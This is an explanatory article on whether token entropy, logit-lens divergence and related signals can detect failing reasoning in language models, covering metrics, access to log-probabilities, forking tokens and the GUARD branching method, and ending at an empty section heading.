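# Entropy anomalies and activation saturation as signs of failing reasoning in language models

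## Next-token distributions, hidden states and failed reasoning

Large language models solve mathematics, logic and coding problems by writing out intermediate steps before they give an answer. The model writes this text, called the reasoning trace, one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. For each token, the model's layers compute values that it uses to assign a probability to every token it could write next. These values and probabilities do not appear in the text. Can they be used to detect failing reasoning before the model gives a wrong answer?

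Evidence from small models suggests that token-level uncertainty can sometimes help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, measured uncertainty at every token while five open-weight models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters worked through GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They reduced each reasoning trace to a few features, such as its mean uncertainty early, midway and late and the slope of the decline, and fitted simple classifiers to them. Given one trace with a right answer and one with a wrong answer, the best classifier ranked the two correctly about four times in five. The best result from the first 300 tokens alone was almost as good, though solutions to grade-school problems are often short, so 300 tokens can be much of the trace. On ProntoQA, a set of small logic puzzles, classification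 was hardly better than chance for the model with the best GSM8K result. The usefulness of these features therefore depends on the model and the task, as well as on what counts as failing.

### From one token to a reasoning trace

Almost all of these models are transformers, and the easiest way to follow a token through one is as a running sum, the view that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) take in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. The model looks up the latest token in a table and gets a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer then adds to that vector twice. First an attention block gathers information from the vectors at this and earlier positions and adds the result. Then a feed-forward block transforms the vector at its own position and adds that. For layer $\ell$:

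$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

The vector $h_\ell$ is the hidden state of that position after layer $\ell$. A later layer can cancel what an earlier layer added only by adding its opposite. "Activations" is a looser term for all such internal values, and "activation saturation" is an umbrella term for cases where activations, or quantities computed from them, have reached a limit or stopped changing.

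After the last layer, $L$, the model normalizes the hidden state, which brings it to a standard scale, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. This gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{v'} e^{z_{v'}}}$$

With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. They depend only on the gaps between logits, so adding 10 to all three logits changes nothing, while doubling them widens the gaps and raises the leading token's probability to about 0.87. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the whole final stage, which outputs the next-token distribution, as $\text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_L))$, where LN is the normalization.

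Greedy decoding selects the most probable next token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, usually after a temperature setting has sharpened or flattened them. The model appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation for the next position. The finished reasoning trace contains only the chosen tokens, so a reader cannot tell whether a given token had a probability of 97 per cent or 40 per cent. Finding out requires recording the distributions during generation or running the model over the text again.

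### Entropy, and what it is uncertainty about

Shannon entropy condenses a distribution into a single number for how spread out it is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$$

Entropy calculated with the natural logarithm is measured in nats. If four possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is about 0.17 nats, and the three unlikely tokens contribute more than four fifths of it. If the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is about 1.28 nats, close to the 1.39 that four equally likely tokens would give. The maximum for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens is about 11.5 nats, reached only when all the tokens are equally likely.

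Entropy measures only the model's uncertainty about the next token, not its doubt about the solution. If the four tokens at 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 are "So", "Thus", "Hence" and "Therefore", the entropy is high even though the choice between them doesn't affect the mathematics. Entropy can also be low when the model makes a mistake, because it may assign 97 per cent probability to every token of a misremembered formula.

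Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, formally draw this distinction between the entropy of the next token and the entropy of the answer given everything written so far. They plotted token entropy for two Qwen models on problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, and it fell at similar rates in correct and incorrect solutions. This example covers only two models and one exam, and the shapes of the curves could still differ in subtler ways, such as those that Grünefeld and colleagues used.

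*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) gives a multiple-choice example in which low entropy on the answer letter did not guarantee a stable answer. A small model answered "D" with a token entropy of zero to three decimal places. Five samples for the same question gave D, A, B, D and C, so the entropy of the sampled answers (answer entropy) was about 1.33 nats. The correct answer was B. The variation is a little odd, since a token with nearly all the probability should be sampled nearly every time. Presumably the samples used a higher temperature, or their text diverged before the answer letter.

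### Comparing one layer with another

Some of the proposed warning signs concern how a prediction forms inside the layers, and these need a way to say how far apart two distributions are. The usual choice is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = H\!\left(\frac{P+Q}{2}\right) - \frac{1}{2}H(P) - \frac{1}{2}H(Q)$$

The measure is the entropy of the average of the two distributions minus the average of their entropies. If $P$ and $Q$ are identical, the result is zero. If they share no tokens, it is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats, which is the entropy of a fair coin toss. For the two worked distributions above, matched token for token, it is about 0.22 nats. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) use the measure in *Think Deep, Not Just Long* because it is symmetric and bounded. The order of the two distributions makes no difference, and the value stays finite even when one of them gives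 a token no probability.

An intermediate layer produces a hidden state but no next-token distribution. Because this state is a vector of the same size as the final one, researchers can skip the remaining layers and apply the final normalization, the unembedding matrix and the softmax to it directly. This method, called the logit lens, gives a provisional next-token distribution for that layer.

*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) credits the logit lens to the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who applied it to GPT-2 in 2020. The technique assumes that intermediate states already use the same coordinates as the output, which *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, lists as its main limitation. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work to argue that direct projection yields meaningful distributions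 without extra training, but *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) warns that the results can be unreliable and uses a "tuned lens", which learns a correction for each layer. A large divergence between an early layer and the last under the plain logit lens may therefore mean that the prediction changed between them, or that the lens decoded the early layer incorrectly.

### What counts as failed reasoning

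Researchers use the terms "failing reasoning" and "degraded reasoning" for three different events: a wrong final answer, the first invalid step, and a trace that loops or never concludes.

A wrong final answer is the easiest kind of failure to establish, because a program can extract the answer and compare it with the key. Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) define failure this way in *How Language Models Fail*, and Grünefeld and colleagues in effect do the same. The label applies to the whole trace and doesn't show where the reasoning went wrong.

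In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split the reasoning traces of a 1.5-billion-parameter model at blank lines. To find the first invalid step, they had Gemini 3 Pro label each segment as valid or invalid, with human checks. They define a failure onset as the point where an invalid segment follows a valid one. They count a segment as invalid only if its error prevents the right final answer, which ties the label closely to the outcome.

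Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a stricter standard in *ProcessBench*, a collection of 3,400 solutions in which human experts marked the earliest error of any kind, whether or not the final answer was correct. The experts marked only the earliest error because later steps are hard to grade. If one line finds that $x = 2$ when it should be 3, the algebra after it may be valid and still give a wrong result. Annotators did not always agree even on the earliest error. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three annotators, out of at most five, agreed on its label, and they discarded about 30 per cent.

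Solutions with right answers often contain invalid steps. Among the *ProcessBench* solutions with a right answer, the share containing an error ranged from 3.5 per cent on GSM8K to 51.8 per cent on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. Those solutions came from open models of 2024, but newer models also make errors on the way to right answers. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) used a panel of models to look for defects in nemotron-3-super's solutions to AIME 2026 problems. The panel flagged about one defect per solution when the answer was right and nearly five when it was wrong. For defects it considered fatal, the averages were 0.17 for right answers and 2.31 for wrong ones.

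*GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning from a supplied text, reports that 49.5 per cent of traces with at least one step unfaithful to the text still reached the right answer. The model sometimes relied on memorized knowledge that happened to fit, and sometimes corrected itself later. A perfect detector of bad steps would therefore look mediocre if it were graded on final answers.

Looping is a different kind of failure because there may be no single step to blame. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, count a response as looping if it contains the same 30-gram, a run of 30 consecutive text units, at least 20 times. By that test, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 looped in 76 per cent of its responses to AIME problems at low temperature, and the 32-billion-parameter version in 37 per cent.

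*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) defines a loop by its content, as a model repeatedly resuming from a point it has already identified as wrong. Of the failed AIME 2025 traces from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, 83 per cent contained such a loop under greedy decoding and 48 per cent under nucleus sampling, which draws at random from the most likely tokens. A trace that restarts a failed argument in new words each time meets this definition but may not meet the earlier one.

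*Circular Reasoning* (2026) reports severe repetition in both closed and open reasoning models, and distinguishes loops of numbers from loops of statements. Kim and colleagues use a wider category, "reasoning collapse", which includes repetition, endless loops, incoherence, drift to another problem, and invented theorems. GPT-5, acting as judge, identified it in 58 per cent of 9,644 incorrect responses from five Qwen models.

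A signal that detects one of these events may not detect the others. Pipis and colleagues note that a model's confidence in continuing a repetition grows as the text repeats, so a detector that looks for high entropy could miss an endless loop. Data selection also limits Grünefeld and colleagues' four-in-five result to traces that reached a final answer. They forced an end to the reasoning in unfinished traces from their two reasoning models, allowed 512 more tokens, and dropped the traces that still had no final answer, which removed about 10 per cent of the samples for each model.

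### Scoring a warning signal

The four-in-five figure is an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). When a score is used to flag errors, its AUROC is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Grünefeld and colleagues' best value on GSM8K was 0.807, from a Qwen 2.5 model, but the same type of classifier reached only 0.519 for that model on ProntoQA.

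AUROC is convenient because it needs no threshold and does not depend on how common errors are. The second property can also make a detector look more useful than it is when errors are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a detector flags 40 of them along with one in ten of the right answers. Its AUROC would be high, but it would also flag 95 of the 950 right answers, so only 40 of the 135 flagged answers, or about 30 per cent, would be wrong.

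Thoria and colleagues, whose failure rates ranged from 5 to 84 per cent, use PR-AUC for this reason. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that are flagged. PR-AUC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold loosens. Random guessing gives a PR-AUC equal to the share of wrong answers, so the value is hard to interpret without knowing that share. A PR-AUC of 0.42 is far above chance when 10 per cent of answers are wrong, but barely above it when 40 per cent are. Neither measure shows whether a score works for a trivial reason, such as wrong answers tending to be longer.

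Self-consistency is a simple alternative to any signal from inside a single trace. It samples several answers to the same question, takes the most frequent one, and uses the rate of agreement as a confidence score. In the multiple-choice example above, it would have chosen D, which was wrong, but only two of the five samples agreed on that answer. Thoria and colleagues tested this method on three models, with 15 samples per question, using GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The agreement rate reached a PR-AUC of about 0.78, compared with about 0.42 for entropy and related features from one trace.

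Self-consistency needs 15 traces where the other method needs one. If a model takes the same wrong approach every time, the samples agree and self-consistency assigns high confidence to a wrong answer, however many samples are drawn.

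## Measuring entropy while a model writes

Calculating token entropy takes only one trace, but it also requires the model's probabilities for the possible tokens at each position. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can record these, but a trace of 10,000 tokens with a vocabulary of 100,000 produces a billion of them. It is easier to store only the entropy at each position, or only the probabilities of the most likely tokens. The entropies of single tokens then have to be combined into a score for a step or a trace, and the score compared with a threshold.

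### Access to the probabilities

Companies that sell access to closed models return at most a short list of log-probabilities for each token. A log-probability is the natural logarithm of a probability, so −0.05 means a probability of about 95 per cent. Thoria and colleagues retrieved the 200 highest log-probabilities per token from open models, but only the top 20 from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They left out Claude because no log-probabilities were available for it.

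Access to log-probabilities has since narrowed. OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove log-probability settings from a request unless its reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not support that effort level. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, so they may still return log-probabilities, but only for text written with reasoning turned off. Even this access could be unreliable. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users who tested GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 without reasoning generally got a log-probability for the selected token, but requests for two or more top tokens often failed with a server error.

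Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). A developer later reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them but Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not (J_Kvt, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*). A reply on Google's forum called this the intended behaviour for all 3.X models. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, a page on using Claude through OpenAI's software kit, lists the log-probability settings as ignored and the matching response field as always empty. Outsiders therefore cannot measure token entropy while OpenAI's most capable models reason, and apparently cannot measure it at all for Gemini 3 or Claude.

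### Entropy and its close relatives

Several other measures use the same probabilities as entropy. In the table, $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ are the highest and second-highest probabilities and $N$ is the vocabulary size. The last two columns show the value of each measure for the four-token distributions from the previous section.

| Measure | Formula | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
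| Entropy | $-\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$ | 0.17 | 1.28 |
| Margin | $p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}$ | 0.96 | 0.10 |
| Negative log-probability of the top token | $-\ln p_{(1)}$ | 0.03 | 0.92 |
| Size of the 0.9 nucleus | smallest $k$ for which $p_{(1)} + \dots + p_{(k)} \geq 0.9$ | 1 | 3 |
| Self-certainty | $-\frac{1}{N}\sum_v \ln(N p_v)$ | 2.08 | 0.12 |

A high margin or self-certainty indicates confidence, while high values of the other three indicate uncertainty. Self-certainty, which Chen and colleagues used as a baseline, measures how far the distribution is from one in which all tokens are equally likely. It weights every token in the vocabulary equally, so the thousands of very unlikely tokens largely determine its value.

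These measures can disagree. Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, as might happen when a model could equally well use either of two methods. At another position, one token has a probability of 0.5 and the remaining 0.5 is spread evenly over 500 tokens, as might happen with a name the model has only partly learned. The negative log-probability of the top token is 0.69 in both cases. The margin is 0 in the first case and about 0.5 in the second, so the first looks more uncertain by that measure. The second looks more uncertain by entropy, which is 3.80 nats compared with 0.69 in the first, and by the size of the 0.9 nucleus, which is 401 tokens compared with 2.

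Thoria and colleagues also measure near-ties, the fraction of the top $K$ tokens whose probability is at least 90 per cent of the highest. Since they divide by $K$, two tied tokens give a value of 0.1 in a list of 20 and 0.01 in a list of 200, so near-tie values from GPT-4o and an open model are on different scales.

A cruder measure may be nearly as useful. Grünefeld and colleagues calculated both entropy over the full vocabulary and $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the selected token, which is highest when $p$ is 0.5. Classifiers that used only one of the two measures reached similar AUROCs, up to 0.78. At least for small models, much of the useful information seems to be in the probability of the selected token, which is also the value a restricted interface is most likely to return.

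### What a truncated list leaves out

Suppose an interface returns two tokens, with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.35, and the remaining 5 per cent lies evenly on 1,000 tokens that it does not return. Each unseen token has a probability of 0.00005, and together they contribute:

$$1{,}000 \times 0.00005 \times \ln\frac{1}{0.00005} = 0.05 \times 9.90 \approx 0.50 \text{ nats}$$

The two visible tokens contribute 0.67 nats to a true entropy of about 1.17 nats, so a sum over them misses more than 40% of it.

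One remedy is to rescale the visible probabilities so that they add up to 1, as Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026), in *HALT*, do with the top 20. In this example that gives 0.66 nats, which is no improvement. *Entropy Heat-Mapping* (2025), which looks for errors in text that GPT models have transcribed from images, treats all the unseen probability as one extra token. The result here is 0.82 nats. This method can never overestimate the entropy, because dividing one token's probability among several always raises it. (The formula there uses base-2 logarithms and gives bits; multiplying by 0.69 converts them to nats.)

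*Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) calculates the most entropy that could be missing by assuming that the unseen probability is spread evenly over every other token the model could sample. If the unseen probability is 5 per cent and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the limit is about 0.73 nats. The limit falls to about 0.34 nats if the system samples only from the 50 most probable tokens.

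Across 12 models, Shapiro and colleagues found that the top token held 57 to 65 per cent of the probability, the top five 88 to 98 per cent, and the top 20 between 95 and 99.7 per cent. They conclude that entropy computed from the top 20 closely approximates the full value. That seems right near 99.7 per cent, but at 95 per cent the missing part can be as large as in the example above. If these figures are averages over tokens, as seems likely, the loss also varies between tokens. An uncertain prediction leaves more probability outside the top 20, so truncation lowers entropy spikes more than the flat stretches between them.

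Comparisons made with the same cut-off are more robust than individual values. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) analysed the top 100 tokens, then repeated the analysis with the top 5,000. Instruction tuning still reduced uncertainty in all 12 comparisons of models and tasks, but the reductions were generally larger with 5,000 tokens.

Truncation affects some measures more than others. The margin needs only two probabilities, and a list of 20 tokens gives the exact size of the 0.9 nucleus if those tokens hold at least 90 per cent of the probability. Self-certainty requires probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Thoria and colleagues warn that missing tail probability makes both mean entropy and the mean negative log-probability less reliable, though their formula for the mean negative log-probability depends only on the top token.

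### From tokens to a score for the trace

Take an invented trace of twelve tokens in three steps, with these entropies in nats:

- Step 1: 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2
- Step 2: 0.1, 0.1, 3.0, 0.2
- Step 3: 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2

The mean over the trace is 0.38 nats, the same as if every token had 0.38 nats. The step means are 0.15, 0.85 and 0.15, so the second step stands out. The maximum is 3.0. If the trace continued for another 1,188 tokens at the ordinary level of 0.15, its mean would fall to 0.152, almost hiding the spike.

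The maximum keeps the spike, but one harmless choice between "So" and "Thus" can determine the maximum for the whole trace. It also can't fall as the trace grows, so longer traces tend to have higher maxima even if their reasoning is no worse. Averages over steps avoid much of this, but they depend on where the steps begin and end, and a spike raises the average of a long step less than that of a short one.

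Researchers often combine several summaries. Thoria and colleagues give their classifier the mean and maximum of each measure over the whole trace and also over the first 128 to 2,048 tokens, because they expected some failures to show early. Grünefeld and colleagues use the early, middle and late means and the slope, which preserve some information about how the measure changes over the trace. On GSM8K, their classifiers outperformed mean self-certainty for four of the five models, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.49 for Llama 3.1.

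Shapiro and colleagues tested more directly how much information a summary loses. They used the top-20 log-probabilities of Llama 3.1 8B to detect hallucinations, among which they count arithmetic mistakes and invalid inferences. They scored detectors by F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. The best classifier that used only summary statistics for each response scored 0.43, while a small neural network that processed the log-probabilities token by token scored 0.67. That network processes each response both forwards and backwards, so it needs the complete response. A forwards-only version, which could work during generation, scored 0.60.

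Shapiro and colleagues used Llama to compute log-probabilities for responses from existing datasets. These measure how predictable each response was to Llama, whether or not Llama had written it, so the experiment is quite different from monitoring a model as it reasons.

### Thresholds and why they do not transfer

An entropy threshold of 1 nat, for example, means different things for different models, and even for one model at different settings. Temperature has the most obvious effect. The sampler divides every logit by the temperature before applying the softmax, so for the logits 2, 1 and 0 the entropy is 0.83 nats at a temperature of 1 and 0.56 at 0.6. Chen and colleagues used the temperatures the developers recommended, 1.0 for the GPT-OSS models and 0.6 for DeepSeek-R1-70B and Qwen3-30B-Thinking. Calculating entropy from the original logits removes the direct effect, but the temperature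 still influences which tokens the model selects, and therefore all the later distributions.

Tokenization, the way a model divides text into tokens, also affects the measured entropy. For example, a model might be about to write a two-digit number and assign equal probability to all 100 possibilities from 00 to 99. If its vocabulary has a token for each number, there is one position with an entropy of 4.61 nats. If it writes one digit at a time, there are two positions with 2.30 nats each. The total uncertainty about the number is the same, but a threshold of 3 nats would flag only the single-token case.

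Doubling the vocabulary size raises the maximum possible entropy by 0.69 nats. The effect on actual entropy is usually much smaller, because most of the vocabulary has almost no probability. Vocabulary size matters more for self-certainty, whose formula contains it and averages over all tokens, including the unlikely ones.

For some models, a fixed threshold may even flag the more accurate responses. Chen and colleagues sorted sampled responses into five groups by mean entropy and compared the groups' accuracy. The correlation between lower entropy and higher accuracy was 0.995 for GPT-OSS-120B at low reasoning effort on GPQA Diamond. It was −0.80 for Qwen3-30B-Thinking on HMMT 2025, a mathematics competition for school students, which means that lower-entropy responses tended to be less accurate. A correlation over five groups is a rough measure, but a difference this large makes it hard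 to justify using one model's threshold for another.

A fixed threshold therefore needs to be calibrated on labelled answers from the model it will be used on. Shapiro and colleagues set a single threshold on validation data and applied it to ten kinds of task, but they trained a separate detector for each model.

The alternative is to compare each token with the trace so far, for example by flagging it if its entropy exceeds 95 per cent of the earlier values. This quantile threshold adapts to the scale of a model's entropies. In the twelve-token trace above, a fixed threshold of 0.3 nats flags only the spike. If another model's entropies were all twice as high, the fixed threshold would flag six of the twelve tokens, but a quantile threshold would flag the same tokens for both models.

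If the general level of entropy stays steady, a threshold at the 95 per cent quantile flags about one token in twenty, or some 500 in a trace of 10,000, whether or not the reasoning is sound. If the model is uncertain from the start, high entropy is normal for that trace and doesn't stand out. The first few tokens also provide too little history for a meaningful quantile. A quantile threshold is better suited to finding unusual moments within one trace than to deciding which of two traces is less reliable.

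### Entropy over repeated answers

Answer entropy reflects uncertainty about the answer, but measuring it requires several complete traces. For ten traces of 10,000 tokens each, the model must generate 100,000 tokens. Measuring token entropy takes almost no computation beyond the single trace the model is already writing.

Counting answers is straightforward when they are option letters or numbers in a standard form. Otherwise the wording gets in the way. If five samples give "1/2", "0.5", "0.50", "2/4" and "1/3", a program that compares only the characters finds five different answers and an entropy of 1.61 nats. Four of them are the same number. Semantic entropy deals with this by first grouping responses that have the same meaning, then calculating the entropy over the groups $c$:

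$$SE = -\sum_c p(c)\ln p(c)$$

With groups of four and one, the result is 0.50 nats.

*A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) describes one implementation, which samples ten responses and uses a second, smaller model to judge whether one response implies another. Two responses belong in the same group if each implies the other. Comparing every pair of the ten responses in both directions would take 90 judgements, but comparing each response with one member of each existing group would usually take fewer. Thoria and colleagues say the version that Farquhar and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024 requires five to ten generations per question.

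## Entropy spikes: forks in the reasoning and the start of errors

Most tokens in a reasoning trace have almost no entropy, but a minority have a lot. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving AIME problems. About half had an entropy below 0.01 nats. If there are only two candidates for a token, this means one has a probability of about 99.9 per cent or higher. One token in five had an entropy above 0.672 nats, close to the 0.69 nats of a fair coin toss.

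Other measurements also show that entropy is unevenly spread across tokens. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) reports that the 60 per cent of tokens with the lowest entropy contribute almost nothing to the total entropy. In the two collections of mathematical reasoning analysed in *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026), only one token in 200 has an entropy above about 1.6.

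An entropy spike is a token or step whose entropy is far above the recent level, but researchers have not agreed on a threshold. In a trace of 10,000 tokens, a threshold of 0.672 nats might flag 2,000 tokens, while one near 1.6 nats might flag only about 50.

### Forking tokens

To see which words the model was uncertain about, Wang and colleagues calculated the average entropy of each token that appeared more than 100 times. Connectives such as "however", "thus" and "because" had the highest averages, along with words that introduce an assumption, such as "suppose". Word endings and fragments of code or formulas had the lowest. Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy minority "forking tokens" because they see them as points where the model chooses between lines of reasoning.

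They tested this idea by sampling with one temperature for tokens above 0.672 nats and another for the rest. Lowering the temperature reduced AIME scores much more when it applied to the high-entropy tokens. Raising it worked much better on those tokens than on the others, where it could produce nonsense. Part of this result is expected whatever role the high-entropy tokens play, because when a token already has a probability of 99.9 per cent, lowering the temperature changes almost nothing and raising it mostly adds wrong digits and misspelt words. The experiment shows where randomness is tolerable, but not that each high-entropy token is a decision about the solution.

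The paper is best known for its result on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this kind of training, a model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the answers, and updates make the tokens of successful solutions more probable and those of failed solutions less probable. Wang and colleagues applied these updates only to the 20 per cent of tokens with the highest entropy. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model then scored 56.7 per cent on AIME 2025, compared with 45.6 per cent when trained on all tokens, and its average over six mathematics benchmarks was 70.7 instead of 66.6. The average gain was 3.0 points for the 14-billion-parameter model and only 0.5 for the 8-billion-parameter one. Training on the other 80 per cent of tokens made results much worse. The method also beat training on all tokens for a Llama model, but both versions scored so low on AIME that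 Wang and colleagues consider this evidence less convincing.

These findings do not suggest that high entropy is a symptom of failure. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the tokens with the highest entropy before training tended to gain the most entropy during training, while the model became more accurate. A detector that flagged every high-entropy token would have raised more warnings as the model improved.

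### Tokens that change the answer

Wang and colleagues identify forking tokens by their entropy. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, use the same name for something they test directly, a token whose replacement by a likely alternative leads to a very different outcome. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The model writes a response, and the researchers record the most likely tokens at each position.
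2. At every position they insert each alternative that has a probability of at least 5 per cent and let the model write 30 continuations from there.
3. A second model extracts the final answers, which gives a distribution over answers for each position in the original response.
4. A statistical model looks for positions where that distribution changes abruptly.

The procedure uses about a million tokens for each response, so Bigelow and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on only 30 questions from each of seven tasks. One question asked the model to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. Until the 34th token, the most likely final answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct. The model then wrote "Mia", the first name of an actress born on 19 June 1967, and nearly all continuations from that point gave Mia Sara as the answer.

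On one physics question, GPT-3.5 reached a fork that an entropy monitor could have detected. It had set up an equation that gives the right answer, 8.9 m/s², but wrote 9.8, the familiar value for gravity on Earth. The token "9" had a probability of 54 per cent and "8" had 29 per cent, so the entropy at that point was at least 0.99 nats.

Other forks are harder to anticipate. In a word problem about electricity use, the most likely answer was $3,528 if the model opened a parenthesis after "weekly consumption" and $504 if it wrote "by" instead. Both answers were wrong. A fork in this sense can also occur at low entropy. If one token has a probability of 95 per cent and the only alternative has 5 per cent, the entropy is 0.20 nats, but the alternative is still likely enough for this procedure to test and may lead to a different answer.

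These small chances add up over a response. If each of 100 tokens carries a 2 per cent chance of a swing to a different answer, the chance of no swing at all is only about 13 per cent. Bigelow and colleagues estimated the chance of no swing for each of their responses, and for most it was below 20 per cent, even counting only large shifts in the distribution of answers. A single response from GPT-3.5 was therefore a poor guide to what the model would answer on another attempt.

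To estimate how many high-entropy tokens are strategic choices, *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares them with "planning tokens", which it identifies by their function in the solution. Most planning tokens were among the 30 per cent of tokens with the highest entropy, but fewer than 10 per cent of the high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. Many of the rest may have reflected only different ways to phrase a sentence or carry out a calculation.

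### Entropy at the start of an error

The most direct evidence that errors begin with spikes comes from Zhu and colleagues' study of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They used problems from AIME and AMC, an easier competition in the same series. In each trace, they located the failure onsets, the points where an invalid step follows a valid one.

More than 85 per cent of the onsets fell within the first 30 per cent of the trace, and 43.5 per cent of the traces contained exactly one invalid step. After an onset, the model usually kept writing plausible steps that were consistent with its mistake. Zhu and colleagues call this an "epistemic spiral", and it made the failed traces much longer than the successful ones.

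That extra length also makes the onsets look earlier. A mistake at step 15 is halfway through a trace that stops at step 30, but only a quarter of the way through if the model keeps checking and restarting until step 60. Because the mistake affects the length used to calculate its position, a monitor that watched only the opening of a trace might miss more onsets than the 85 per cent figure suggests.

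Zhu and colleagues then averaged token entropy within each step and aligned the traces at their onsets. Mean entropy was sharply higher at the onset than in the steps around it. Across all steps, invalid ones had higher mean entropy than valid ones (p < 0.001), with a long tail of very uncertain steps. With many steps, however, even a modest difference in means can reach that significance level while the two groups overlap considerably.

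They also returned to the last valid step of each failed trace and sampled several new continuations. In more than 20 per cent of cases, at least one continuation reached the right answer, so some failures came from a bad choice at a point where the model could still have succeeded. This percentage depends on the number of attempts, since a model with a 5 per cent chance of success per continuation would succeed at least once in ten tries about 40 per cent of the time. Most failed traces did not recover in any of the samples, even though sampling restarted from a valid step.

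### Branching at a spike

Zhu and colleagues turned these findings into a method called GUARD, which intervenes while the model is writing:

1. When a new step begins, GUARD compares the entropy of its first token with all earlier token entropies in the trace. It acts if the new value is above the 90 per cent quantile.
2. The model writes three continuations of up to 200 tokens from the same point. One continues normally, one begins with "Wait," and one begins with "Let me reconsider:".
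3. GUARD calculates the mean token entropy of each continuation, keeps the lowest and discards the other two. The model carries on from there.
4. Once 80 per cent of the 10,000-token budget is gone, branching stops. If the model is then about to write "Wait", GUARD inserts the marker that ends the reasoning, so the model has to answer.

The table shows the average accuracy over eight mathematics, science and coding benchmarks, with the average token count in brackets. The last column shows the results for self-consistency with four traces.

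| Model | No intervention | GUARD | Vote over four traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 36.2% (6,600) | 45.0% (7,300) | 42.6% (24,400) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 51.3% (6,000) | 59.8% (6,700) | 53.4% (21,800) |
| QwQ-32B | 61.8% (6,600) | 71.3% (7,500) | 63.1% (21,800) |

GUARD also raised the average score of Llama 3.1 8B, which has no special training for long reasoning, from 19.6 to 26.7 per cent on five mathematics benchmarks. These are large gains for a method that adds little to the length of the output. However, some individual results are based on few problems. AIME 2024 has 30, so the smallest model's rise from 20 to 33.3 per cent amounts to four more right answers.

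The gains do not show how much the spikes themselves contribute. Zhu and colleagues tested GUARD on the 7-billion-parameter model with one part removed at a time. Average accuracy fell from 59.8 to 54.3 per cent without the normal continuation, to 55.4 without the "Let me reconsider:" branch, and to 57.1 without the "Wait," branch. On GPQA Diamond, however, removing the "Wait," branch raised accuracy by about eight points.

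Removing the late-stage control caused the largest loss. Accuracy fell to 53.0 per cent, only 1.7 points above the model with no intervention. On AIME 2024, the model solved 18 of the 30 problems with the full method, 11 without the late-stage control and 10 with no intervention. The control reacts to the remaining budget and the word "Wait", without measuring entropy. It presumably helps because a model that has to stop gives an answer it would otherwise never have reached.

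Branching at spikes and late-stage control may depend on each other, since branching near the end of the budget could itself be harmful. Separating their effects would require one run with late-stage control alone and another that branches at random steps instead of at spikes. Zhu and colleagues report neither. When they raised the spike threshold to the 95 per cent quantile, average accuracy fell to 54.8 per cent, so the benefit does not seem to come only from the most extreme spikes.

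### Instability and the timing of its peak

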